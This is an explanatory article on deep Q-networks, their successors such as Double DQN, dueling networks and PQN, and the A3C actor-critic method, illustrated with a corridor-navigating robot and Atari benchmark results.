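# Deep Q-networks and asynchronous actor-critic methods in robot navigation and control

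## What a robot has to learn from its sensors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. In robotics the adjustable part is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out movement commands. Two methods from the 2010s set the pattern for much of this work: the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict how well each action will turn out, and the asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools what they learn. (The agent is whatever does the choosing; here, the program that steers the robot.)

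Robots could find their way around buildings long before deep reinforcement learning. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe the classical method in *An Overview of Perception and Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. The robot works out where it is while it builds a map, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A planner then finds a collision-free path across the map, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. Engineers can inspect the output of each stage. A learned policy replaces most of these stages with a single function from sensor readings to actions, so engineers have no map to check when the robot takes a wrong turn.

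### The corridor robot

A small example can illustrate nearly all the definitions. Its numbers come from *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016) trained a camera-guided agent in simulated rooms. A wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera stands in an office corridor, and there is a charging dock somewhere in the building. The robot has four actions: moving forward or back half a metre, and turning left or right 90 degrees. It earns 10 points for reaching the dock, which ends the run, or episode, and loses 0.01 points for every other step. A separate low-level controller drives the wheels, so even here learning replaces only part of the classical chain.

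At each time step, the camera provides an observation, here a single image. The policy, the learned rule, maps the observation to an action or to probabilities over the four actions. The robot moves and receives a reward of 10 or −0.01, and the camera provides the next image. The sequence of images the policy receives while the robot acts is the observation stream.

Each camera image comes from an underlying state, which is the full situation of the robot and its world, including the robot's position and heading, its battery charge, and the person about to step out of an office. The same action doesn't always change the state in the same way, because wheels slip. Zhu and colleagues imitated this by adding a little random noise to every step and turn. Many papers, including theirs, use "state" to mean the camera image itself, but the distinction matters a good deal for robots.

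### Return, and what an action is worth

A reward scores one step. What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and for the corridor robot it is 0.99. If the robot reaches the dock on its n-th step, the dock reward contributes 10 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ and the penalties for the earlier steps add up to 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so the return is 11 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The return is 9.05 if the robot arrives on the tenth step, 8.09 on the twentieth, and 3.07 on the hundredth. A robot that never reaches the dock has a return of −1.

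The discount gives the robot much more reason to hurry than the step cost does. If it arrives on step 20 instead of step 10, it loses 0.96 points, of which the discount accounts for 0.87 and the step cost for 0.09.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting rewards: it keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. He uses the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 beyond the last. With γ at 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value, so the robot gets no guidance anywhere else. With γ at 1, both directions from the middle cell look equally good, since the robot can eventually reach the goal either way. With γ at 0.9, the best action is worth 1 in the cell next to the goal, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the farthest, so the robot can reach the goal by moving towards higher values.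 As a rule of thumb, a discount of 1 − 1/T makes the agent look about T steps ahead. For the corridor robot that is 100 steps, or 50 metres of straight driving. A dock 300 metres away would add only about 0.02 to the return, so these settings suit an office floor but would work poorly in a large warehouse.

Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a choice is:

- The state value, V, is the expected return from a state if the robot follows a given policy.
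- The action value, Q, is the expected return if the robot takes one particular action now and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, Q − V: how much better the action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state.

Suppose the robot is facing the dock from three forward steps away, its wheels don't slip, and it has the best possible policy. Moving forward has a Q of 9.78. Each of the other three actions has a Q of 9.57, because it takes another step to undo, so the robot arrives on step five instead of step three. V is 9.78, since the best policy moves forward. Subtracting V from each Q gives an advantage of 0 for moving forward and −0.21 for each of the others.

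These numbers depend on the policy as well as the place. Suppose a worse policy goes forward half the time at this spot and turns left the other half, and always turns back after a left turn. V falls to 9.57. The left turn is now worth only 9.36, because the robot may turn left again once it has turned back. Going forward is still worth 9.78, so its advantage is now +0.21. The advantages always average to zero when each action is weighted by how often the policy chooses it.

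A wrong move in a corridor reduces the return only slightly, because the robot can usually reverse it. The values of the right and wrong moves therefore differ by about 2 per cent, and a network that predicts returns must have a smaller error than that to rank the actions reliably. This is one reason to learn advantages directly. Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that learning which of two actions is better is easier than learning the return from either.

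### Two corridors that look the same

The standard mathematical model behind these definitions is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent observes the full state. A policy that uses only the current state can therefore be optimal. When the sensors show only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that policies using only the current observation are generally not optimal in that case.

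Robots can observe only part of the state of their environment. For example, the office might have a north corridor and a south corridor with the same carpet, lamps and blank end wall. To reach the dock, the robot must turn left at the end of the north corridor but right at the end of the south corridor, then move three steps forward. A wrong turn takes it through a fire door that locks behind it. The camera produces the same image at both end walls, so the policy must respond the same way at both.

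If the robot starts in either corridor equally often, a policy that always turns left earns 9.67 in the north corridor and −1 in the south, or 4.34 on average. Always turning right earns the same average, as does choosing at random, whatever the odds. If the robot's input identified the corridor, it would earn 9.67 every time. Neither more training nor a larger network will close that gap, because the image doesn't show which corridor the robot is in.

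Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing, and his example is an image of a door that could belong to many places, each requiring a different action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper, encountered the same problem in video games, where a single screen is not enough to tell what is happening. A laser scanner does not solve it either. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics*, list colour and depth cameras, motion sensors and laser rangefinders together, and conclude that one reading from any of them can hardly contain everything the robot needs for its later decisions.

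The robot may well have already observed the information it is missing. If a sign reading "North" hangs at the corridor's entrance, the robot has already driven past it, and a policy with memory can use the sign to turn the right way. In theory, the best remedy is a belief state, which gives the probability of every possible state based on everything the robot has observed and done so far. Computing one exactly is impractical for all but small problems, so practitioners use two kinds of memory that require less computation.

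Frame stacking feeds the network the last few images at once. Zhu and colleagues stacked four, which is enough to show how the robot has just been moving. But at half a metre per step, four images span at most a metre and a half of travel, so they no longer include a sign ten metres back. A recurrent network instead keeps an internal summary and updates it with every new image, so in principle it can retain information about the sign for as long as it matters. Murphy reports that recurrent policies often work well but typically do not plan actions solely to gather information, such as driving back to read the sign.

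Corridors that look alike are also a problem for the classical pipeline. Tang and colleagues note that SLAM systems that match visual features between frames lose robustness where textures are sparse or repetitive. But SLAM at least carries an estimate of position from one step to the next, whereas a policy that reads single images keeps no information between steps.

### Training a network on its own experience

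A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in images as numbers (the network of Zhu and colleagues takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values) and outputs a handful of numbers, for instance one for each action. In ordinary labelled learning, every training image comes with the right answer, and the training program adjusts the weights by stochastic gradient descent. It runs the network on a small random batch of images and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the answers and might be the average squared error. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

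The same procedure trains a reinforcement learning agent, but under harder conditions. First, nobody gives the agent the right answer. The corridor robot instead receives a reward, which is −0.01 for every action until it first reaches the dock by chance. When it then receives a reward of 10, some of the credit belongs to a turn it made forty steps earlier, but the reward doesn't indicate which turn. In the Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used, the delay between an action and its reward could be thousands of steps.

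Gradient descent works best when the examples in a batch are independent of one another. But a robot's observations come in order, and each image shows almost the same stretch of wall as the one before. From a batch of consecutive images, the network learns only about that wall, and the update can spoil what it had learned about the rest of the building.

The robot's training images also change as it learns. Arulkumaran and colleagues give the example of an indoor robot, whose decisions about where to go determine which rooms it sees. Mnih and colleagues point out that if moving left looks like the best action, training samples from the left-hand side will dominate, and if the estimate then shifts to favour the right, the samples will shift too. A robot that comes to prefer left turns for a bad reason may therefore stop collecting the images that would correct it. Mnih and colleagues argue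 for this feedback loop without measuring it, but the reasoning is clear. They warn that it can leave the network stuck on a poor policy or make its weights diverge.

Researchers can collect labelled photographs once and reuse them for years, but a real robot has to drive to get each new observation, and it may hit something on the way. Most training therefore happens in simulation. Simulated images and motion differ from real ones, a mismatch called the sim-to-real gap, so a policy that does well in the simulator can do worse on a real robot.

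### Learning from one's own actions or from others'

A robot that always takes the action it currently rates highest never learns whether another was better. During training it therefore has to explore, most simply by acting at random a small fraction of the time. It is not obvious what the robot should learn from these random moves.

An on-policy method learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including its random moves, while an off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. Suppose the robot is three steps from the dock and moves forward. At the next position its current estimates are 9.890 for going forward and 9.673 for turning left, but it turns left to explore. An on-policy method scores the original forward move using the left turn that followed, which gives −0.01 + 0.99 × 9.673, or 9.57. An off-policy method scores the same move as if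 the best-rated action had followed, which gives −0.01 + 0.99 × 9.890, or 9.78. These scores are the targets for updating the estimates. Tai and colleagues make the same distinction between two older algorithms, the on-policy SARSA and the off-policy Q-learning, which differ only in the target they use.

The choice between off-policy and on-policy learning determines which data the robot can use. Off-policy learning can use experience from an earlier version of the policy, a log file or a human driver. On-policy learning needs fresh experience after every change to the policy, but its values reflect the robot's current behavior. If random moves near a staircase sometimes end in a fall, the on-policy value of driving near the staircase accounts for those falls. DQN is off-policy, so it can store its experience and reuse it in shuffled order. A3C is on-policy and gets varied data from many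 copies of the agent exploring different places at the same time.

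## Learning action values with a deep Q-network

A deep Q-network predicts the value of each available action from the latest observations. The agent normally takes the action with the highest predicted value. The network learns through a version of Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that estimates each action's value as if the agent will take the highest-valued action next.

Q-learning rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action now to the values of the actions available one step later:

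Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], with the maximum over all next actions a′

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. Q\* is the action value under the best possible policy, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, such as a wheel slipping. The corridor robot's off-policy target of 9.78, three steps from the dock, follows this equation.

A program can solve a small problem with a table that has one entry for each pair of state and action. It repeatedly replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the equation until the entries stop changing. A table is impractical for camera images because a camera almost never produces the same image twice, and a table can't apply a value learned for one image to a similar one. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, which tends to give similar images similar values. DQN also uses the last few observations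 in place of the state.

### One pass through the algorithm

The first DQN, which Mnih and colleagues built in 2013 to play Atari video games, converted each screen to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input was a stack of the last four of these frames, or 28,224 numbers. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, which let it play roughly four times as many games with the same computation. For Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues used every third frame, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent saw only every fourth.

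The network's first layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge appears. A fully connected layer combines the results, and the last layer has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single run therefore gives the values of all the actions, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an extra input and had to run the network once for every action. The 2015 version of DQN had three convolutional layers instead of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives its size as about 1.5 million weights.

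The agent then acts epsilon-greedily, picking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1, where every action is random, to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there.

The program stores the result as a transition (o, a, r, o′): the stacked frames, the action, the reward and the next stacked frames. These go into a replay memory that holds the most recent million. After each step, the program draws a minibatch of 32 transitions at random and computes a target y for each one:

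y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′; θ⁻), or just y = r if the episode ended there

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the Q-network. The Q-network's own weights are θ, and the loss is the average squared difference between target and prediction:

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(o, a; θ))² over the minibatch

Suppose the minibatch includes a transition in which the corridor robot drove forward and received −0.01. The target network's best value for the next observation is 5.0, which would be about right 60 steps from the dock. The target is −0.01 + 0.99 × 5.0, or 4.94. The Q-network currently predicts 4.5 for going forward, so the error is 0.44. A gradient step changes θ to move the prediction slightly towards 4.94, with the target held fixed and θ⁻ unchanged. The robot didn't try the other three actions, so they contribute nothing to the loss, but their values may shift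 a little because they share most of the network's weights.

Nearly all of that target came from the network's own estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it works only because real rewards keep entering the calculation. When the robot first reaches the dock, the target for its last move is exactly 10. Later updates can pull the estimate for the move before it towards 9.89, and the one before that towards 9.78, until the dock's reward has influenced the estimates along the whole corridor.

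Finally, the program copies θ into θ⁻ at fixed intervals, and the target network doesn't change between copies. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the standard interval as 10,000 frames.

### Why DQN needs a memory and a frozen copy

Without a replay memory, the program would train on transitions in the order they arrived and then discard them. The corridor robot covers at most 16 metres of one corridor in 32 consecutive steps, whereas 32 transitions drawn at random from the memory can come from anywhere it has been. The memory also mixes data from many past versions of the policy, so a sudden preference for left turns does not immediately fill the training data with left turns.

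Replay also gets more learning out of each step. At each step, the 2013 procedure stores one transition and draws 32, so it uses each transition about 32 times on average before overwriting it. That matters for a robot that has to drive to collect its data. The corridor robot would have to drive up to 500 kilometres to collect a million transitions, so in practice its memory would hold every transition it had ever recorded, including images of furniture that somebody has since moved.

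The target network addresses a different problem, which arises when one network computes both the prediction and the target. In the example above, an update raises the prediction from 4.5 to 4.6. The next image shows nearly the same stretch of corridor, so the same update might well raise its best value from 5.0 to 5.1. The target would then rise to 5.04, and the error would still be 0.44. If the next image's value rose slightly faster than the prediction, the error would grow with every update and the values could increase without limit. If a frozen copy of the network computes the target instead, the target stays at 4.94 and the error falls to 0.34. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly explains that with a single network, each update changes predictions and targets together, which can lead to divergence.

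However, the frozen copy slows learning. If the values were in a table, each new copy would carry the dock's reward only one step further back, so the reward would take about 60 copies to reach a place 60 steps away. A network can shorten this delay by generalising between similar images. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) shows the trade-off in experiments with tables. With short intervals between copies, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium intervals, it was often fast but then stopped improving, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Practitioners still choose the interval largely by trial. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), there is strong evidence that target networks help in practice, but the usual theory does not fully explain why, even for linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

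The best-known evidence for both devices is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. DeepMind published it with the 2015 version of DQN, and Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
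| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone raised the score more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. Adding the target network to replay multiplied the Seaquest score by 3.5, but raised the scores in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders by only a fifth to a third. The smaller differences are uncertain because the table covers five games and doesn't show how much scores varied between repeated runs, but the gap between the first and last columns is far too large to be due to chance.

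### The Atari results

The 2013 system had replay but no separate target network. Mnih and colleagues trained it on seven games, using the same network and settings for each. On every game, its average score was higher than those of the earlier learning methods they compared it with. It also outscored an expert human player on three games: 168 to 31 in Breakout, 470 to 368 in Enduro, and 20 to −3 in Pong. It scored far below the human on Q\*bert (1,952 to 18,900) and Seaquest (1,705 to 28,010), which Mnih and colleagues attributed to these games requiring a strategy over long stretches of time.

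During training, they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game. This would suit a robot badly. For the corridor robot, the penalty for a single step would become as large as the reward for reaching the dock.

In 2015 a larger DeepMind team tested the version with a target network on 49 games, again using the same settings for every game. On a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a professional human tester scores 100, it scored above 75 per cent on 29 of the games. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported a median of 93.5 per cent over the 49 games and a mean of 241.1 per cent. The mean is higher because of a few very high scores.

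Those agents always began a game from nearly the same position, and an Atari game plays out identically if the player repeats the same moves, so an agent could do well partly by memorising a sequence. To test for this, researchers started the agents from 100 points in a human expert's game. DQN's median over the 49 games was 47.5 per cent in this test, although episodes were also longer. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller drop on 57 games, from 79.1 to 68.5 per cent. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, lists partly memorised solutions among DQN's weaknesses, along with strange behaviour when somebody adds irrelevant graphics to the screen. Both weaknesses would be serious in a robot, which never starts from exactly the same place twice.

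Van Hasselt and colleagues trained for 200 million frames per game, which took about a week on one graphics processor (GPU) and equals 39 days of continuous play at normal speed. With one decision every four frames, this amounts to 50 million decisions per game. The corridor robot would have to drive up to 25,000 kilometres to make that many.

### Overestimation and Double DQN

DQN tends to predict values that are too high because its target uses the maximum of the estimated action values. Suppose the corridor robot is at a spot where all four actions are truly worth 5.0, and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to 1 in either direction. The estimates average 5.0, but the highest of the four is 5.6 on average, because the maximum tends to pick the estimate with the largest upward error. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that for m equally good actions with errors of this kind, the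 bias is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for eighteen. They also prove that even if the errors aren't random, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)) when the errors across the m actions average zero and have a mean square of C.

Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier positions. In practice the excess varies from place to place, so the robot may head for a corridor simply because its estimates there are less accurate. If every value rose equally, the ranking of the actions would stay the same and the excess would do no harm. The bias disappears where one action leads the others by more than the errors can overturn. Three steps from the dock, going forward leads by 0.21, so errors of up to 0.1 either way cannot change which action ranks highest.

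Double DQN uses two networks to separate choosing the next action from valuing it. The Q-network picks the action it rates highest, and the target network supplies the value of that action:

y = r + γ Q(o′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(o′, a; θ)

If the target network gives 5.6 for going forward and 4.9 for turning left, while the Q-network gives 4.9 for going forward and 5.1 for turning left, the two methods produce different targets. DQN uses the target network's highest value, 5.6, which gives a target of 5.53. Double DQN selects the left turn because its Q-network value is higher, then uses the target network's value for that action, 4.9, which gives a target of 4.84. An error therefore has its full effect on the target only if it appears in both networks. The networks are not fully independent, because the target network is an old copy of the Q-network and is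 identical to it just after each copy.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games. Double DQN, with settings tuned for ordinary DQN, raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, and from 47.5 to 88.4 per cent with the human starting points. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply. A rising prediction can therefore mean that training is going wrong, although Mnih and colleagues recommended the average predicted value in 2013 as a smoother measure of progress than the score.

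### Dueling networks and prioritised replay

Action values can lie even closer together than the corridor robot's. Wang and colleagues measured the gap in Seaquest, where the best action led the runner-up by about 0.04 on average while the state value averaged about 15. Their dueling network splits after the convolutional layers into two streams. One predicts a single state value V, the other predicts an advantage A for each action, and the last layer adds them:

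Q(o, a) = V(o) + A(o, a) − average of A(o, a′) over all actions a′

Subtracting the average is necessary because the network could otherwise add any constant to V and subtract it from every A without changing Q. It also makes V the average of the action values instead of the state value. For the corridor robot three steps from the dock, V would be 9.62, the average of the four action values, instead of 9.78. Every update trains V, whichever action the robot took, so all the actions benefit. In a small simulated corridor, Wang and colleagues found no difference in learning speed with five actions, but the dueling network learned faster when they added five or fifteen more actions that did nothing. On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score from 132.6 to 151.5 per cent over a Double DQN of similar size, and did better on 43 of the games. Limiting the size of each gradient accounted for most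 of a separate rise from 117.8 to 132.6, a gain nearly as large as that from the new architecture.

Prioritised replay changes which stored transitions the program trains on. Ordinary replay draws every transition with equal probability, so a robot that has reached the dock once in 10,000 steps will rarely train on that event. Prioritised replay more often draws transitions with a large gap between target and prediction, such as the first arrival at the dock. Because this distorts how often each kind of event appears, the method gives frequently drawn transitions less weight in the update. In the results Wang and colleagues tabulate, prioritised replay raised Double DQN's mean score from 307.3 to 434.6 per cent but its median only from 117.8 to 123.7 per cent, which suggests that most of the gain came from a minority of games. Combined with the dueling network, it reached a median of 172.1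 per cent.

*Rainbow* (2017) combined these three improvements with three others in one agent, which achieved higher final scores than earlier agents and learned more from the same amount of data. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more. Its agent trains on 200 million frames within 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. Across 60 Atari games, the average of the middle half of its scores is 7.4 times the human level. It also learned to play 3D games such as Mario Kart.

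### Training without replay or a target network

All these agents kept the replay memory and the target network, but Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their method, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), runs many copies of the simulator at once. The agent acts epsilon-greedily in each copy for a few steps, and the program trains the network on that batch, then discards it. The copies are in different places, so the data are varied and the program doesn't need old data to break up long runs of similar images.

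PQN uses layer normalisation (LayerNorm) instead of a target network to keep learning stable. For each input, LayerNorm shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that they have a mean of zero and a standard spread. This limits how far an update for one observation can raise the value of the next, which caused the runaway targets. Gallici and colleagues prove that with LayerNorm and a mild penalty on large weights, updates in a wide enough network converge, even with off-policy data and no target network. The proof assumes learning rates that shrink over time, and it does not guarantee that the network converges to the true values. PQN also converged on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge, mostly because of LayerNorm.

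PQN also uses a target that looks further ahead than one step. The program works backwards through each short run and blends the rewards that actually followed with the network's estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [λ Rₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(oₜ₊₁, a′)]

Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary one-step target, and larger values give more weight to the rewards that followed. Suppose the corridor robot starts two steps from the dock and reaches it, but its network still values the position in between at 5.0. The one-step target is 4.94. With λ at 0.65, the best setting in the Atari tests, the target is −0.01 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5.0), or 8.16, much closer to the true 9.89. The dock's reward therefore raises the values of positions farther back in the corridor in far fewer updates.

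PQN reached human level on 40 of the 57 Atari games. It matched Rainbow's median score after a few hundred million frames. Gallici and colleagues estimate that it did so up to 50 times faster, because Rainbow needs about three days per game. Rainbow learned slightly more from each frame. PQN did worst on games where rewards are hard to find, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to epsilon-greedy exploration. When they gave PQN a replay memory of a million transitions, the final score stayed the same but training took about six times as long, probably because the program kept fetching random entries from about 30 gigabytes of GPU memory.

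PQN's speed depends on a simulator that can run many copies of the robot efficiently. PQN can run with a single environment, but one real robot gathers data slowly, so discarding each batch is much more wasteful. Replay is therefore still attractive for learning on hardware, while PQN suits simulation, where most robot policies are trained.

*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a new set of image-processing layers. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) uses PQN to study how parallel data collection affects methods that learn values, and *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it as the value-learning method in experiments on agents that face many tasks. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps a target network and tries to make better use of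 it.

### A short list of actions

Like every version of DQN, PQN still picks the highest value from a list of action values, both to act and to compute its targets. The list is short for eighteen joystick positions or the corridor robot's four moves, but an arm with seven joints and five possible speeds for each has 78,125 combinations, and the network would need an output for every one. The robot would try most of them rarely or never, so their estimates would be poor and the maximum over them would be badly inflated. If a motor accepts any speed within a range, the actions can't be listed, and the program has to search for the best one at every step. The corridor robot avoids this only because a separate controller turns "forward half a metre" into wheel speeds.

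## Learning a policy and a value with parallel actors

A policy network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The robot draws its next action from those probabilities, so it doesn't need a value for every possible move. For a motor that accepts any speed, the network can instead output the centre and spread of a bell curve over speeds, so the program never has to search for the speed with the highest value. A3C trains such a policy alongside a prediction of the state value.

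### Raising the probability of good actions

DQN learns by correcting predictions, but a policy network has no prediction to correct. It learns by policy gradient: the program lets the robot act, then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. The simplest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and moves the weights θ a small step in the direction

∇ log π(a | o; θ) × R

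Here π(a | o; θ) is the probability of action a after observation o, R is the return from that step on, and ∇ is the gradient. The logarithm compensates for how often the robot tries each action, so a rare action gets fewer but larger updates.

The rule is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the corridor robot is three steps from the dock, picks one of its four actions at random, and then follows the best policy. Going forward gives a return of 9.78 and any other action gives 9.57. Both returns are positive, so the update makes the chosen action more likely even when it is the wrong one. With a step size of 0.1, and treating the action scores behind the probabilities as directly adjustable, choosing left raises its probability from 25 to 46 per cent, while choosing forward raises its probability from 25 to 47 per cent. Only the difference between these two increases favours going forward,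 so the robot needs many attempts to learn that it is better.

Subtracting a baseline from the return removes most of this noise. With the average return over the four actions, 9.62, as the baseline, the left turn scores −0.05 and going forward scores +0.16. Taking a left turn now lowers its probability to 24.9 per cent, and going forward raises its probability to 25.3 per cent. The average update towards going forward is the same as before. Because the action probabilities add up to one, subtracting the same constant from every return has no effect on the average update, provided the constant doesn't depend on the action chosen.

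The usual baseline is the state value V, which makes R − V an estimate of the advantage. The policy is the actor, and the part of the network that predicts V is the critic. The critic's predictions can also replace rewards that haven't arrived yet. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic*, point out that methods relying on complete runs have high variance and need a lot of data. However, the critic's errors distort the actor's updates, especially early in training.

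### One thread of A3C

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C. They ran 16 copies of the agent on one ordinary machine with no graphics processor. Each copy is a thread, a separate stream of computation with its own simulator, and all the threads train one shared set of weights. A thread repeats this loop:

1. It copies the shared weights into its own network.
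2. It acts for up to t_max steps, drawing each action from the policy, and stops early if the episode ends. In the Atari and car-racing experiments t_max was 5.
3. It sets R to 0 if the episode ended, and otherwise to the critic's value for the last observation.
4. It works backwards through the steps. At each one it replaces R with r + γR, then adds to its running total the gradients that move the policy by the advantage R − V and the value towards R.
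5. It applies the total to the shared weights and starts again.

Written out, the advantage of the action at step t is

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(oₜ₊ₖ) − V(oₜ)

where k is the number of steps left in the segment. Everything before the final subtraction is an n-step return: real rewards for k steps, then the critic's estimate for the rest.

Suppose the corridor robot drives the last three steps to the dock and the critic rates the positions along the way at 6, 7 and 8. The rewards are −0.01, −0.01 and 10. The episode has ended, so R starts at 0 and the thread calculates backwards from the last row of this table:

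| Step | Reward | Return R | Value estimate V | Advantage R − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 9.7811 | 6 | 3.7811 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 9.89 | 7 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

All three forward moves become more likely, and all three value estimates rise. The dock's reward immediately affects the update for the first move. A one-step target would have given that move an advantage of only 0.92 (−0.01 + 0.99 × 7 − 6), because it would have used the critic's low estimate for the next position.

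The advantages here are large mostly because the critic's predictions are too low. If it already predicted 9.7811, 9.89 and 10, the same moves would have an advantage of zero and the policy would not change. An actor-critic agent therefore learns fastest when results differ most from the critic's predictions, whether or not the actions were especially good.

If the segment ends in the middle of a corridor, the critic's value estimate for the final state is used in place of the rewards that would have followed. For five steps with a reward of −0.01 each and a final value estimate of 5.0, the return is 4.71 for the first step and 4.94 for the last. The last step gets a one-step return, the step before it a two-step return, and so on.

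A policy trained this way can become certain too early. If turning left pays off a few times by luck, its probability may approach 1, and the robot then stops trying anything else. Mnih and colleagues counter this by rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o)

The entropy H of the corridor robot's policy is 1.39 when its four actions are equally likely and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Adding an entropy term with weight β changes the policy's update to ∇ log π(a | o) × (R − V) + β∇H, and β was 0.01 for Atari and car racing. At a single position with fixed action values Q, the two terms balance when each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/β). With β at 0.01, an action whose value is 0.21 higher than the next best is almost certain to be chosen, while one whose value is 0.01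 higher is only 2.7 times as likely as the next best.

Threads write to the shared weights without locks, so none waits for another. Two threads can overwrite parts of each other's updates, but adding up gradients over several steps makes this rarer. The threads also share the running averages that set the step size for each weight. In comparisons on four games, sharing these averages made training less sensitive to the learning rate than keeping separate ones for each thread.

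### Parallel actors in place of replay

Whereas DQN's replay memory mixes experience from different times, A3C, like the later PQN, mixes experience gathered in parallel from different places. Successive updates to A3C's shared weights therefore come from unrelated positions. Because A3C doesn't replay old data, it can learn on-policy.

The 2016 experiments support this explanation. Mnih and colleagues also trained three value-learning methods with parallel threads and no replay, and all three learned stably. Each thread drew its final rate of random actions from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5, so the threads explored to different degrees. These methods still used a shared target network, so the result shows that parallel threads can replace replay, but not that they can also replace DQN's other stabilising device. A3C, by contrast, has no target network.

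Running many copies of a simulator doesn't help if they all do the same thing. Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that some runs with many simulators failed very early because all the games started in similar positions. They fixed this by taking a random number of random actions in each simulator before training began. Robots trained in hundreds of simulated corridors need varied starting positions for the same reason.

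A3C trains on each step once and then discards it, whereas Stooke and Abbeel give eight uses per step as the standard figure for DQN. The 2013 procedure used each step 32 times, but later versions of DQN train only after every fourth action. As with PQN, the lack of reuse matters little in a fast simulator but a good deal on hardware, where sixteen copies of the agent would also need sixteen robots. Mnih and colleagues themselves suggested adding replay where acting takes more resources than updating the network.

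### The 2016 results

The main test covered 57 Atari games, with play starting from positions taken from human games. Scores are again percentages of the human level. Gorila is a version of DQN spread over many machines, and LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network.

| Method | Training time | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9 | 47.5 |
| Gorila | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2 | 71.3 |
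| Double DQN | 8 days, GPU | 332.9 | 110.9 |
| Dueling Double DQN | 8 days, GPU | 343.8 | 117.1 |
| Prioritised DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6 | 127.6 |
| A3C | 1 day, CPU | 344.1 | 68.2 |
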